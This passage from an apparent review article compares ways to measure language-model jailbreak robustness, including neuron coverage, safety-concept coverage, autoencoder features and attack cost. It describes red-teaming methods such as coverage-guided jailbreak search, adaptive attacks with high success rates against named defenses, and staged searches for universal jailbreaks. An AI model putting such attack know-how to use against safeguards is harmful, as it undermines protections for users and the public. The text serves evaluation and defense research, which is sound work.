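Ren and colleagues print the fraction upside down, as *n*/(*n* + 1) instead of (*n* + 1)/*n*. For example, if four tests give activations of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5, the variance is 0.05 and σ is about 0.224. The correct formula puts the limit at 0.25, and the printed one puts it at 0.20. A fifth activation of 0.72 is 0.22 from the mean, between the two limits, and it lowers the variance to about 0.048, as the correct formula predicts. With thousands of tests, both fractions are almost exactly 1, so the mistake doesn't affect their conclusion.

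In a large suite, adding any value within about one standard deviation of the mean lowers the variance. If the activations follow a bell curve, about two thirds of new values from the same source fall in that range. Covariances also shrink when a new test is close to average for both neurons. NLC can therefore fall when a tester adds slightly altered copies of existing tests, and rise when the tester adds text that produces very different activations.

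NLC+ avoids the problem by excluding tests that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Suppose three tests produce activations of 0, 1 and 0.5 in one neuron. In that order, the first two give a variance of 0.25, and NLC+ excludes the third because it would lower the variance. If the order is 0, 0.5 and 1, each new test raises the variance, so NLC+ keeps all three and the variance ends at about 0.17.

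Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) make both criticisms of NLC in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They also question the study that introduced NLC, because Yuan, Pang and Wang assumed in advance which test suites should score higher. Ren and colleagues took their ranking of varied and repetitive suites from that study, so their result is open to the same doubt. A set of 5,000 different texts is clearly more varied than copies of a small sample, but a larger set of copies is not obviously more varied than a smaller one. Some of the "failures" may come from assuming that it is.

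### Searching for errors with coverage

A coverage criterion that can't distinguish errors from noise might still help testers find errors, because unusual inputs may be more likely to fail. Ren and colleagues tested this with a fuzzer that turned 1,000 texts into 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. One version only made random changes, while the others also kept any text that raised coverage and altered it further.

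| Method | Adversarial samples among 10,000 | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | Not given |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 | 157 |
| All three criteria | 2,045 | 265 |

With all three criteria, the share of adversarial samples rose from 15.89 to 20.45 percent. This is a gain of 4.56 percentage points, which the abstract reports as a percentage. The fuzzer found about 29 percent more adversarial samples than the random method, which is a useful improvement. The introduction gives the gain as 3.35 percent, which doesn't match any of the reported results.

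Neuron coverage alone found only 15 more adversarial samples than random changes did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Boundary coverage and strong activation coverage each found over 200 more. Both count activations outside a neuron's normal range, so they are especially suited to finding unusual inputs. But Zhou and colleagues ruled both out as impractical for large language models.

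The results on the writing tasks were similar. Altered inputs lowered BLEU, a score for how closely the output matches a reference text, by 7.11 percent when the changes were random, 7.56 percent when they were guided by neuron coverage, and 10.65 percent when they were guided by the three criteria together. The combined method took about 7,700 seconds.

The comparison gives each method the same number of texts but not the same computing time. Measuring coverage takes extra time, which the random method could have used to try more texts. At its success rate of 16 percent, the random method would have needed about 2,900 more texts to find as many adversarial samples as the combined method. Ren and colleagues don't report how long the random method took, so their results don't show which method finds more errors in the same computing time.

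Zhou and colleagues found about three times as many jailbreaks by choosing prompts that raised coverage, a much larger gain than Ren and colleagues got from neuron coverage. The difference may come from the task, since rewriting a whole jailbreak gives a search more options than replacing single words, or from chance, since Zhou and colleagues started with only five jailbreaks.

### Adding attacks to ordinary prompts, and the reverse

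Two studies of harmful prompts seem to conflict on whether neuron coverage detects attacks. Zhou and colleagues added attacks to a suite of ordinary prompts, and coverage rose. In *RACC*, Wei and colleagues added ordinary prompts to harmful ones, and coverage also rose. If coverage rose in the first study because it detects attacks, it should not have risen in the second.

There is no contradiction if coverage rises with any text unlike what is already in the test suite. Suppose a network has 100 neurons, ordinary prompts activate neurons 1 to 60, and attacks activate neurons 41 to 80. Adding the attacks to a suite of ordinary prompts raises coverage from 60 to 80 percent, and adding the ordinary prompts to a suite of attacks raises it from 40 to 80 percent.

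In both cases, the increase is the number of neurons that the new prompts activate and the old ones do not. It is positive whenever each kind of prompt activates some neurons that the other does not. In this example, the harmless prompts add twice as much coverage as the attacks because the suite of attacks left more neurons unused. The size of an increase therefore depends on the starting suite as much as on the added prompts.

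Unfamiliarity also explains other results. Paraphrases added little coverage in the study by Zhou and colleagues because the suite already contained prompts with the same meaning. Noise added nearly as much coverage as adversarial samples did in the study by Ren and colleagues because both sets were about equally new. Texts from a second category raised coverage even though they had nothing to do with errors or attacks.

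This is the simplest explanation that fits all the results, but it hasn't been proven. Neuron coverage could respond strongly to unfamiliar text and also have some extra sensitivity to attacks, which is consistent with the larger increase for adversarial samples in decoder-only models. Zhou and colleagues found that the hidden states contain information that distinguishes attacks, but nobody has shown that neuron coverage separates jailbreaks from equally unusual harmless prompts.

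### What defenders of coverage can answer

Defenders can reasonably reply that Ren and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. Their adversarial samples are ordinary texts with a few letters or words changed, and the models' mistakes are wrong labels, bad translations and bad summaries. A jailbreak may differ from an ordinary request in its whole structure. Ren and colleagues say that attacks such as prompt injection, in which the attacker adds meaningful instructions, are fundamentally different from the noise they studied. Their figure of 0.32 percentage points therefore can't be applied to jailbreaks.

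They also averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in the text, which may hide brief reactions. A neuron with an activation of 1 on one token and 0 on nine others has an average of 0.1, which is below all three of their thresholds. Zhou and colleagues instead measured only the last token of the prompt, where a signal that disappears in an average might still be visible.

These are good reasons to doubt that the result carries over to jailbreaks, but they aren't evidence that coverage detects jailbreaks. Testing that would still require repeating the comparison with jailbreaks and equally unusual harmless prompts.

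A better defense of neuron coverage is that it measures variety, which is useful even if it can't detect attacks. Testers with only a few days could use it to drop near-duplicate attacks and notice when their new ones have become repetitive. Ren and colleagues similarly suggest using it to choose a varied sample when people have time to label only part of a data set.

This use has its own risk, because a test that adds no coverage can still expose a new error. In BERT, the original 5,000 texts already reached 100 percent neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25. A tester who kept only the tests that raised coverage would have discarded nearly all the adversarial samples, even though the model got every one wrong. A higher threshold reduces the problem, but the tester has to find a suitable one for each model.

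Testers can also measure how varied prompts are without neuron coverage, by comparing the texts themselves, for example with a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. This works on closed models too. To add anything, coverage would have to find differences that such a comparison misses, and the studies by Ren and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues don't show that it does.

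### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would have to separate an attack's success from the unfamiliarity of its text. Researchers could test a recent model that has public weights and was trained to refuse harmful requests. They would start with a fixed suite of ordinary and harmful prompts, add equally large sets of new prompts one set at a time, and record how much each set raises neuron coverage.

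| Prompts to add | Unfamiliar text? | Harmful request? | Does the model give forbidden help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed jailbreaks with nearly the same wording | Yes | Yes | No |
| Harmless requests in the style of jailbreaks | Yes | No | No |
| Harmless text from an unrelated source | Yes | No | No |
| Paraphrases of prompts already in the suite | No | Some | No |

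The prompts in the first four sets should have the same range of lengths and be equally unfamiliar relative to the starting suite. The first three sets should also match in style. The researchers would have to measure unfamiliarity with a separate model, because neuron coverage is calculated from the tested model's activations, and using those activations to match the sets would influence the result. They should also choose thresholds on one group of prompts and measure on another, so that they can't tune the criterion to get the result they want.

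If coverage detects successful attacks, the successful jailbreaks should raise it clearly more than the failed ones. If it detects harmful requests, both sets of jailbreaks should raise it more than the harmless requests in the same style. If it responds only to unfamiliar text, the first four sets should all raise it by about the same amount, and the paraphrases should raise it only slightly. The study by Ren and colleagues comes closest to this design because it compares noise and adversarial samples, but it includes no jailbreaks.

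Testers also need to know whether coverage helps them find weaknesses. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that earlier studies had confused the effect of coverage with that of the search used alongside it. Adversarial examples are so widespread among possible inputs that a search for them will succeed almost anywhere. A study that combines such a search with high coverage will therefore find many errors even if coverage contributes nothing.

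To avoid this mistake, researchers would run the same search several times and change only the rule for choosing which prompts to develop further. One version would choose prompts that raise coverage, a second those whose text differs most from earlier prompts, and a third those that came closest to succeeding. A fourth would choose at random, as a baseline. Each version would get the same amount of computing, including any used to measure coverage, and would start from many different jailbreaks instead of five.

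The researchers should then count distinct weaknesses, because a hundred successful jailbreaks may all exploit the same one. They could train a copy of the model to refuse one jailbreak, check which others stop working, and count all the jailbreaks blocked by that repair as one weakness. They would repeat this with the remaining jailbreaks until none worked. After each repair, they would also check that the model still answers harmless requests, because a repair that made it refuse everything would block every jailbreak and make them all look like one weakness.

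In this second experiment, the coverage-guided search could find the largest number of distinct weaknesses even if the first experiment showed that neuron coverage responds only to unfamiliar text. Developers would then have a good reason to use it. But if choosing prompts by their text worked just as well, testers could get the same benefit without access to the model's internals.

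## The case for covering safety concepts instead of neurons

If neuron coverage rises with any unfamiliar text, one remedy is to measure only activity related to safety. Wei and colleagues argue that most of what a model's neurons compute is unrelated to safety, so a score that counts them all is mostly noise. They add that the neuron criteria suit image-classifier attacks, which change a few pixels, better than jailbreaks, which depend on the text's meaning. Their method, RACC (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria), therefore measures coverage over a few dozen directions in the hidden state that are associated with harmful requests.

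Like Zhou and colleagues, they want a score that responds to jailbreaks but not to paraphrases. They also want harmless prompts to add nothing to the score, because such prompts can't show whether the model refuses harmful ones.

### From harmful prompts to directions

The tester begins with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, drawn evenly from the categories of harm under test. The tester runs each prompt through the model and records the model's hidden state at four middle layers (15 to 18 of 32). Each layer gets a coverage score, and the final score is the average of the four.

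At each layer, the tester subtracts the average of the 100 hidden states from each of them. Each prompt is then a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, and the points are centered on zero. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Wei and colleagues keep the first 64 directions and call them safety concepts.

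To measure a new prompt, the tester projects its hidden state onto each direction. With *h*(*x*) for the hidden state of prompt *x*, *μ* for the calibration average and *v*ⱼ for direction *j*, the prompt's activation on that direction is:

*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − *μ*)

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the products. Each prompt shrinks from several thousand numbers to 64.

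Subtracting the average removes whatever all 100 harmful prompts have in common. Despite their name, the "safety concepts" are therefore directions that describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, not how they differ from harmless ones. In practice, the directions often separate prompts by subject. In Vicuna, a small chatbot with public weights, the prompts with the highest activations on one direction were about making weapons at home. Those on another were about harassing colleagues, and those on a third were about self-harm.

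### Six ways to count coverage

Three of the six criteria treat each direction separately and closely resemble the criteria for neurons:

- **Safety feature coverage** is the share of directions whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test.
- **Top-k feature coverage** is the share of directions that are among the *k* most active on at least one test. Wei and colleagues set *k* to 2.
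- **Feature intensity coverage** splits the range of each direction into ten sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach.

The others measure combinations, because Wei and colleagues expect complex attacks to mix several kinds of harm. Two of them use clusters, which the tester makes beforehand by sorting the calibration prompts into 32 groups with similar activations:

- **Semantic cluster coverage** is the share of clusters to which at least one test belongs. A test belongs to the cluster with the nearest center.
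- **Pairwise concept coverage** is the share of pairs of directions that are both active on the same test.
- **Cluster boundary coverage** is the share of clusters with at least one test that belongs to them but lies far from their center. Wei and colleagues think successful attacks often lie in these sparse regions, where the boundary between allowed and forbidden is least clear.

For *n* directions and *M* clusters, three of the formulas are:

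safety feature coverage = (number of directions *j* with *f*ⱼ(*x*) > ε for some test *x*) / *n*

pairwise concept coverage = (number of pairs *i*, *j* with *f*ᵢ(*x*) > ε and *f*ⱼ(*x*) > ε for the same test *x*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

cluster boundary coverage = (number of clusters with a test *x* that belongs to them and lies more than δ from their center) / *M*

The threshold ε is 5 for single directions and 2.5 for pairs, and δ is 8. With 64 directions there are 2,016 pairs.

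The formulas count only positive activations, but PCA doesn't fix the sign of a direction. PCA can equally well return "toward weapons" or "away from weapons", so the score may depend on which one the software returns. Taking absolute values would avoid this. Wei and colleagues call the activation a "magnitude", but their formula keeps the sign.

### An example with three directions

Suppose the calibration set produced only three directions, roughly matching weapons, fraud and harassment, and two clusters with centers at (4, 2, 0) and (−4, −2, 0). A tester adds four prompts in turn:

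- a plain harmful request, with activations (6, 3, 0)
- a paraphrase of it, with (5.5, 3, 0.5)
- a harmless request, with (1, −1, 2)
- a jailbreak, with (3, 4, 9)

| Criterion | Harmful request | + paraphrase | + harmless request | + jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Top-1 feature coverage | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Semantic cluster coverage | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
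| Pairwise concept coverage | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| Cluster boundary coverage | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 | 1/2 |

The jailbreak exceeds 5 on the third direction, which no earlier prompt did. It exceeds 2.5 on all three directions, so it covers every pair of them. It belongs to the first cluster but lies about 9.3 from its center (√(1² + 2² + 9²)), which makes it a boundary case.

The harmless request raises only top-1 coverage. Some direction must always rank first, however weak its activation, so a criterion without a minimum value counts even negligible activations as coverage. The same problem appeared in the experiments, where harmless prompts raised top-k feature coverage by 8.79 percent on one benchmark, more than twice the increase in any of the other five criteria.

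### Harmless prompts and paraphrases

Wei and colleagues tested the method on versions of Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 with about 7 billion weights. They took harmful prompts from the benchmarks SorryBench (over 400 prompts in 44 categories) and ORBench-Toxic (thousands in 10). They started with a suite of plain harmful prompts and added equal numbers of other prompts, one kind at a time. The table shows how much coverage grew relative to the starting suite, averaged over the three models. "Concepts" is the average of the six new criteria, and "neurons" is the average of five neuron-level criteria.

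| Prompts added | SorryBench, concepts | SorryBench, neurons | ORBench, concepts | ORBench, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More plain harmful prompts | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
| Paraphrases | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |

The two measures differ most on harmless prompts, which raised the neuron average more than jailbreaks did but barely moved the new score. When Wei and colleagues replaced some of the harmful prompts with harmless ones, the neuron average rose by 16.76 percent on SorryBench and 30.35 percent on ORBench, while the new score fell by 4.90 and 9.57 percent. A tester who relied on the neuron average could improve it by replacing attacks with everyday instructions.

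The comparison with the neuron average is somewhat unfair. Neuron coverage was already at about 99 percent or higher, so it could hardly change, and the average includes top-k neuron patterns, which Zhou and colleagues had found useless for this purpose. But top-k neuron coverage, which Zhou and colleagues recommend, also rose more with harmless prompts (28 and 83 percent) than with jailbreaks (9 and 31 percent).

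The new criteria also give higher scores to suites that cover more kinds of harm. Wei and colleagues built suites of 100 ORBench prompts from two, five or all ten categories. Compared with the two-category suites, the new score was 21 percent higher with five categories and 52 percent higher with ten, while the neuron average was 4 percent lower with five and 1 percent higher with ten. Every suite was the same size, so the number of prompts can't explain the increase in the new score.

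### Jailbreaks compared with ordinary harmful prompts

The evidence that the new score responds to jailbreaks is much weaker. Any new harmful prompts raise the score, so a fair test compares jailbreaks with the same number of plain harmful prompts. On ORBench, jailbreaks raised the new score 1.62 times as much as plain harmful prompts did, but they also raised the neuron average 1.63 times as much. On SorryBench, the ratio was higher for the new score (1.32) than for the neuron average (1.10).

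Even this advantage is unstable. Wei and colleagues ran the comparison for Vicuna on SorryBench several times with the same default settings, as part of different experiments:

| Experiment | Growth from plain harmful prompts | Growth from jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 7.62% | 7.63% |
| Varying the size of the calibration set | 5.76% | 10.20% |
| Varying the number of directions | 7.65% | 7.94% |
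| Varying the thresholds and other settings (average of the six criteria) | 7.51% | 4.53% |

The gap ranges from 4.4 percentage points in favor of jailbreaks to 3.0 points against them. The experiment on thresholds and other settings casts the most doubt on the method. Wei and colleagues write that jailbreaks consistently raised the single-direction criteria more than plain harmful prompts did, but their figures for Vicuna show the opposite. They print 48 comparisons across both benchmarks and all six criteria. Jailbreaks raised coverage more in 6 of them, equally in 3 and less in 39.

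Replacing plain prompts with jailbreaks raised the score in 42 of the 48 cases, usually by a few percent. But in more than half of the 48, it raised the score more than adding jailbreaks to the full suite did. Adding prompts can't lower the score on any of the six criteria, so either the two suites contained different jailbreaks or the figures contain a mistake.

It is also unclear what the jailbreaks were. Wei and colleagues say they took successful ones from the remaining prompts, which could mean rewritten attacks or plain requests that the model happened to answer. If the jailbreaks were plain requests, it would be no surprise that they hardly differed from other harmful prompts.

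So the method's main advantage is that it ignores irrelevant prompts. This helps clean up a large collection of tests, but a red team that writes only attacks has few harmless prompts to filter out.

### Ranking tests and selecting attacks

Wei and colleagues tried the method on two tasks that testers do. In the first, they filled half of a pool with useful harmful prompts and the other half with paraphrases and harmless instructions. They ranked small batches by how much coverage each would add, then counted the useful prompts in the top half.

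| Ranking by | SorryBench | ORBench |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six concept criteria | 70.0% | 67.1% |
| Average of the five neuron criteria | 25.3% | 37.6% |

Random order would score about 50 percent, so ranking by neurons was worse than not ranking at all.

The second task was to pick out successful attacks from a pool based on SorryBench, in which 70 percent of the attacks had failed. After half of the batches, the concept rankings had selected between 110 and 115 successful attacks, depending on the criteria, and the neuron ranking had selected 89. The concept rankings had also reached 37 or 38 of the 44 categories, while the neuron ranking had reached 33. The gain varied by model, and in Llama-2 the three combination criteria found 74 successful attacks and the neuron criteria found 72.

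These are the most practical results for the method, since a team that can check only half of its attacks would find about a quarter more successful ones with it than with neuron coverage. But neuron coverage is a weak baseline, and Wei and colleagues didn't compare their rankings with one based on the text of the prompts, or with taking batches from each category in turn. Taking batches in turn would need no access to the model and would probably reach all the categories quickly.

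The savings are also smaller than they look. To compute coverage, the tester has to run the model on every prompt in the pool, including those the tester then discards. The tester saves only the work of generating and judging answers for the discarded prompts.

None of these experiments links higher coverage to fewer jailbreaks after release. To show that link, researchers would have to repair one copy of a model using a high-coverage test suite and another using a low-coverage suite of the same size, then have a separate red team attack both. The experiments also used only models from 2024 or earlier with at most 13 billion weights, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether the method works on much larger ones.

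### What the calibration set leaves out

Wei and colleagues tested what happens when the test prompts and the calibration set cover different harms. They sorted the ten ORBench categories into five pairs and calibrated the method on one pair at a time. They then measured three suites of 100 prompts, each covering two categories. One suite used both categories from the calibrated pair, another used one of them, and the third used neither.

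The average of the three combination criteria was 13.55 percent lower with one matching category than with two, and 34.24 percent lower with none. The neuron average showed no such pattern. Wei and colleagues conclude that their score measures the specific concepts in the calibration set, not just whether prompts are harmful in general.

That is a fair reading, but the same result shows the method's most serious weakness, which is that the score can only help testers find gaps among the harms they already thought of. A tester who calibrates on hate speech and self-harm gets directions for those subjects, and a suite that covers them all can score 100 percent without any prompts about weapons. If the tester then adds weapons prompts, the score may hardly change. In the three-direction example, a request for some harm missing from the calibration set could easily land at (1, −1, 2), the same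 point as the harmless request, because the projection discards everything outside the three directions.

The score is also too imprecise to show a tester that a suite covers entirely the wrong harms, unless there is a matching suite to compare it with. A suite with no matching category still got about two thirds of a fully matching suite's combination score, and about three quarters of its score for all six criteria.

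Concept coverage is also a poor measure of the variety of attack methods. The calibration prompts are plain requests that differ mainly in subject, so the directions mostly represent subjects too. A test suite that uses one jailbreak technique could score about the same as a suite that uses fifty, if both cover the same subjects. Variety of techniques matters more than variety of subjects for finding universal jailbreaks.

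Enlarging the calibration set helps only if the new prompts add new kinds of harm. Wei and colleagues found that 10 prompts were too few and that 20 were enough for most of the expected differences to appear in Vicuna. SorryBench has 44 categories of harm, so a set of 20 prompts must leave out at least 24 of them. The method can evidently pass its own checks even when its calibration set omits more than half of the known harms.

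### Harm or wording?

Hidden-state directions may also capture how people phrase harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers that detect harmful prompts from hidden states. Zeming Wei, the first author of the work on safety concepts, co-wrote the paper.

The classifiers were more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the collections used to train them, but did badly on prompts from other collections. One for Llama-3.1-8B recognized only 7.5 percent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. To find out why, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers recognized only 8 to 37 percent of these new prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, they recognized 83 to 100 percent. This suggests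 the classifiers had largely learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests.

When Wang and colleagues asked the models whether a prompt was harmful, they answered correctly at least 96 percent of the time. The information is in the model, but simple measurements of the hidden state don't reliably extract it.

This casts doubt on the main result for safety-concept coverage. The harmless prompts in that experiment came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that differ from harmful requests in wording as well as content. Their wording may be why they didn't raise the new score. If so, harmless questions phrased like harmful ones would raise it, and a tester couldn't rely on the score to filter them out.

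There are already signs of this. For each criterion, Wei and colleagues list the ORBench prompt that raised Vicuna's score most. For pairwise concept coverage, it was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers, and for cluster boundary coverage, a request for ordinary sexual advice. Both prompts are harmless, but their subjects also come up in harmful prompts. Two examples prove little, but it would be easy to repeat the experiment with the reworded prompts from Wang and colleagues.

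### Counting features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to get concepts without a list of harmful prompts. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to reproduce its input. A sparse one turns a hidden state *x* into a much longer list *z*, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list. If *x̂* is the rebuilt version, training minimizes:

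‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the error in the rebuilt hidden state. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *z*, multiplied by a constant λ that controls how strongly training pushes entries toward zero. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by collecting the passages that activate it most. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found one feature for questions about robbery, one for cheating on tests, and one that just responds to the word "According".

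They used such features to define feature activation coverage. A language model first picks out the features relevant to a task. The score is the number of these that a set of training examples activates, divided by the number that a large reference collection activates:

feature activation coverage = relevant features active in the training examples / relevant features active in the reference collection

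Li and colleagues wanted to choose better training data, not test models against attacks. In one task, they trained a model to detect toxic messages. How well it did this correlated very closely with how many of the model's relevant features the training data covered (*r* = 0.95), while measures of text variety predicted performance only weakly. Training examples written to activate missing features gave a score of 62.6 out of 100, compared with 58.8 for the best competing method. This is some evidence that looking inside the model helps in choosing training data in a way that comparing texts does not, but detecting toxic messages is a different skill from refusing harmful requests under attack.

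*Qwen-Scope* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, studies a problem closer to jailbreaks. The team identified safety-relevant features that no example in a safety training set activated, then wrote new examples to activate them. These covered 99.74 percent of the target features, while the same number of randomly written safety examples left many uncovered.

The team then trained Qwen3-8B on different mixtures of training examples and calculated accuracy as the average of the share of attacks resisted and the share of harmless requests answered. Accuracy was 71.75 percent with 8,000 ordinary safety examples and 78.75 percent with 120,000. A mixture of 4,000 ordinary examples and 4,000 aimed at missing features came close to the accuracy reached with 120,000 ordinary ones.

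This result comes closest to linking higher coverage with safer behavior. However, the team used coverage to choose the model's training data, not to judge how well the model had been tested. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the ordinary safety examples, so the result may not hold for new kinds of attack.

A red team could list the safety-relevant features, find those that none of its attacks activate, and write attacks to reach them. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for ordinary benchmarks. It found 314 concepts that no question activated in ten benchmarks of facts, mathematics, reasoning and bias. One of the ten concepts with the lowest coverage was about keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for role-play. This concept is plainly relevant to jailbreaks,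 and the researchers found it without listing it in advance.

Bohacek and colleagues point out that the method can only detect gaps for concepts the autoencoder has learned. Those concepts still cover much more than 100 harmful prompts do, because an autoencoder learns from a broad range of text. But *Qwen-Scope* acknowledges that its coverage measure ignores how often and how strongly a feature is active, so one failed attack on a subject counts as much as a thousand varied ones.

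## The case for measuring what a successful attack costs

Coverage scores record what a set of tests has reached, but not how hard the model is to break. AISI and FAR.AI try to measure that difficulty. Skilled attackers with a stated budget try to get past all of a system's safeguards, and the result is the time or money they needed. Burglar-resistant safes are rated in a similar way. A TL-30 safe has withstood 30 minutes of expert attack with tools.

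The approach assumes that a safeguard can be hard to break even if it isn't unbreakable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that the company tries to make them take considerable time and effort to find. The company worries less about narrow jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange does far more work than one who can reuse the same jailbreak throughout.

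### Why a fixed list of prompts misleads

A developer can train a model on the prompts in a public list, or on similar ones. The model then scores well on the list but may still fail against other attacks. Real attackers also change a prompt that fails and try again, and testing with a fixed list doesn't include this.

Tests of GPT-5.6 show that a system can block a known attack and still be vulnerable to others. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With the safeguards on, the most effective one let an attacker complete 10 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same jailbreak let the attacker complete none. But AISI then attacked the system over several rounds, while OpenAI made repairs along the way, and found universal jailbreaks in every round.

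In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested 12 defenses more systematically. For most of these, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with fixed prompts or with general-purpose automated attacks on a small computing budget. The researchers instead adapted their attacks to each defense. They used three kinds of automated attack and an online competition with over 500 human participants, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

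| How the defense works | Attack success rate with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel: bypassed every time; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

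The clearest comparisons come from AgentDojo, where the researchers could change the attack while keeping the benchmark the same. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against all three defenses.

People also found attacks that the software missed. On some of the tests, one automated method succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time. The comparison favors the humans, since hundreds of people could try and only one had to succeed, but it is still a good reason for developers not to rely on automated red-teaming alone.

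The study is strong evidence that fixed lists can make a weak defense look sound, but it is less informative about a commercial chatbot's safeguards. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and the researchers tested the others against planted instructions, usually one defense at a time. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether an attack could break each defense, not how much effort it would take. A defense that falls in a minute could therefore get the same score as one that holds for a week.

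### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long it takes to break a system's safeguards. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered forbidden questions nearly as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

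The time needed varied widely between models. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert took 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier one and over 7 hours to jailbreak the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI has since attacked newer models using requests for help with cyberattacks. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

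| System | Type of request | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| System released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Cyberattacks | Often within hours |

The 40-fold increase is progress, but it is based on only two systems. AISI doesn't name them or say whether the same company made both. The 10-minute result also depended partly on luck, since the expert used a weakness that was already public. The later system required a new jailbreak, and AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer than 7 hours to develop one.

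The 2026 figures concern a different type of request, so they don't show that progress has stopped. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also gave AISI help that ordinary attackers don't get. AISI's experts could read the exact wording of the safety policy and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI reported before launch. AISI expects further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

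Even for a single model, the time a successful attack takes depends on what the attacker wants. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that publishes only the time for its best-defended subject could therefore make its model look much harder to attack than it is. Davies also says that models with public weights are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

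More capable models are not reliably harder to break. Using results from a public attack competition, AISI found that models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10 percent of the variation in their robustness. AISI attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much work companies put into their safeguards. If that is right, a test of attack cost measures something that companies can change.

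### Dollars per jailbreak

FAR.AI expresses the cost in money. Its 67 attack techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 from a single experienced red-teamer. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

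Trying every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers worked in stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per subject and kept it only if it worked on at least half. They then tried the remaining combinations on 24 other requests, again keeping those that worked on at least half. Finally, they tried the combinations that were left on all 72 requests, and counted a combination as universal for that subject if it worked on at least 54 of them (75 percent).

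Three automated judges assessed whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful information. The researchers compared their verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The judges wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 percent of real successes. The published number of jailbreaks is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

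The best-known results are the average costs per universal jailbreak found by the random search, about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The searches found 63 and 18 jailbreaks respectively, which implies total costs of around $3,700 and $5,000.

Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would pay to find just one jailbreak:

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

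The attacker screens each combination on 8 requests, as the researchers did, and drops any that fail on more than half. A combination that passes gets a total of 103 attempts, enough to be fairly sure that it is universal. If a share *s* of combinations pass the screening, the average number of attempts per combination is 8 + *s* × (103 − 8).

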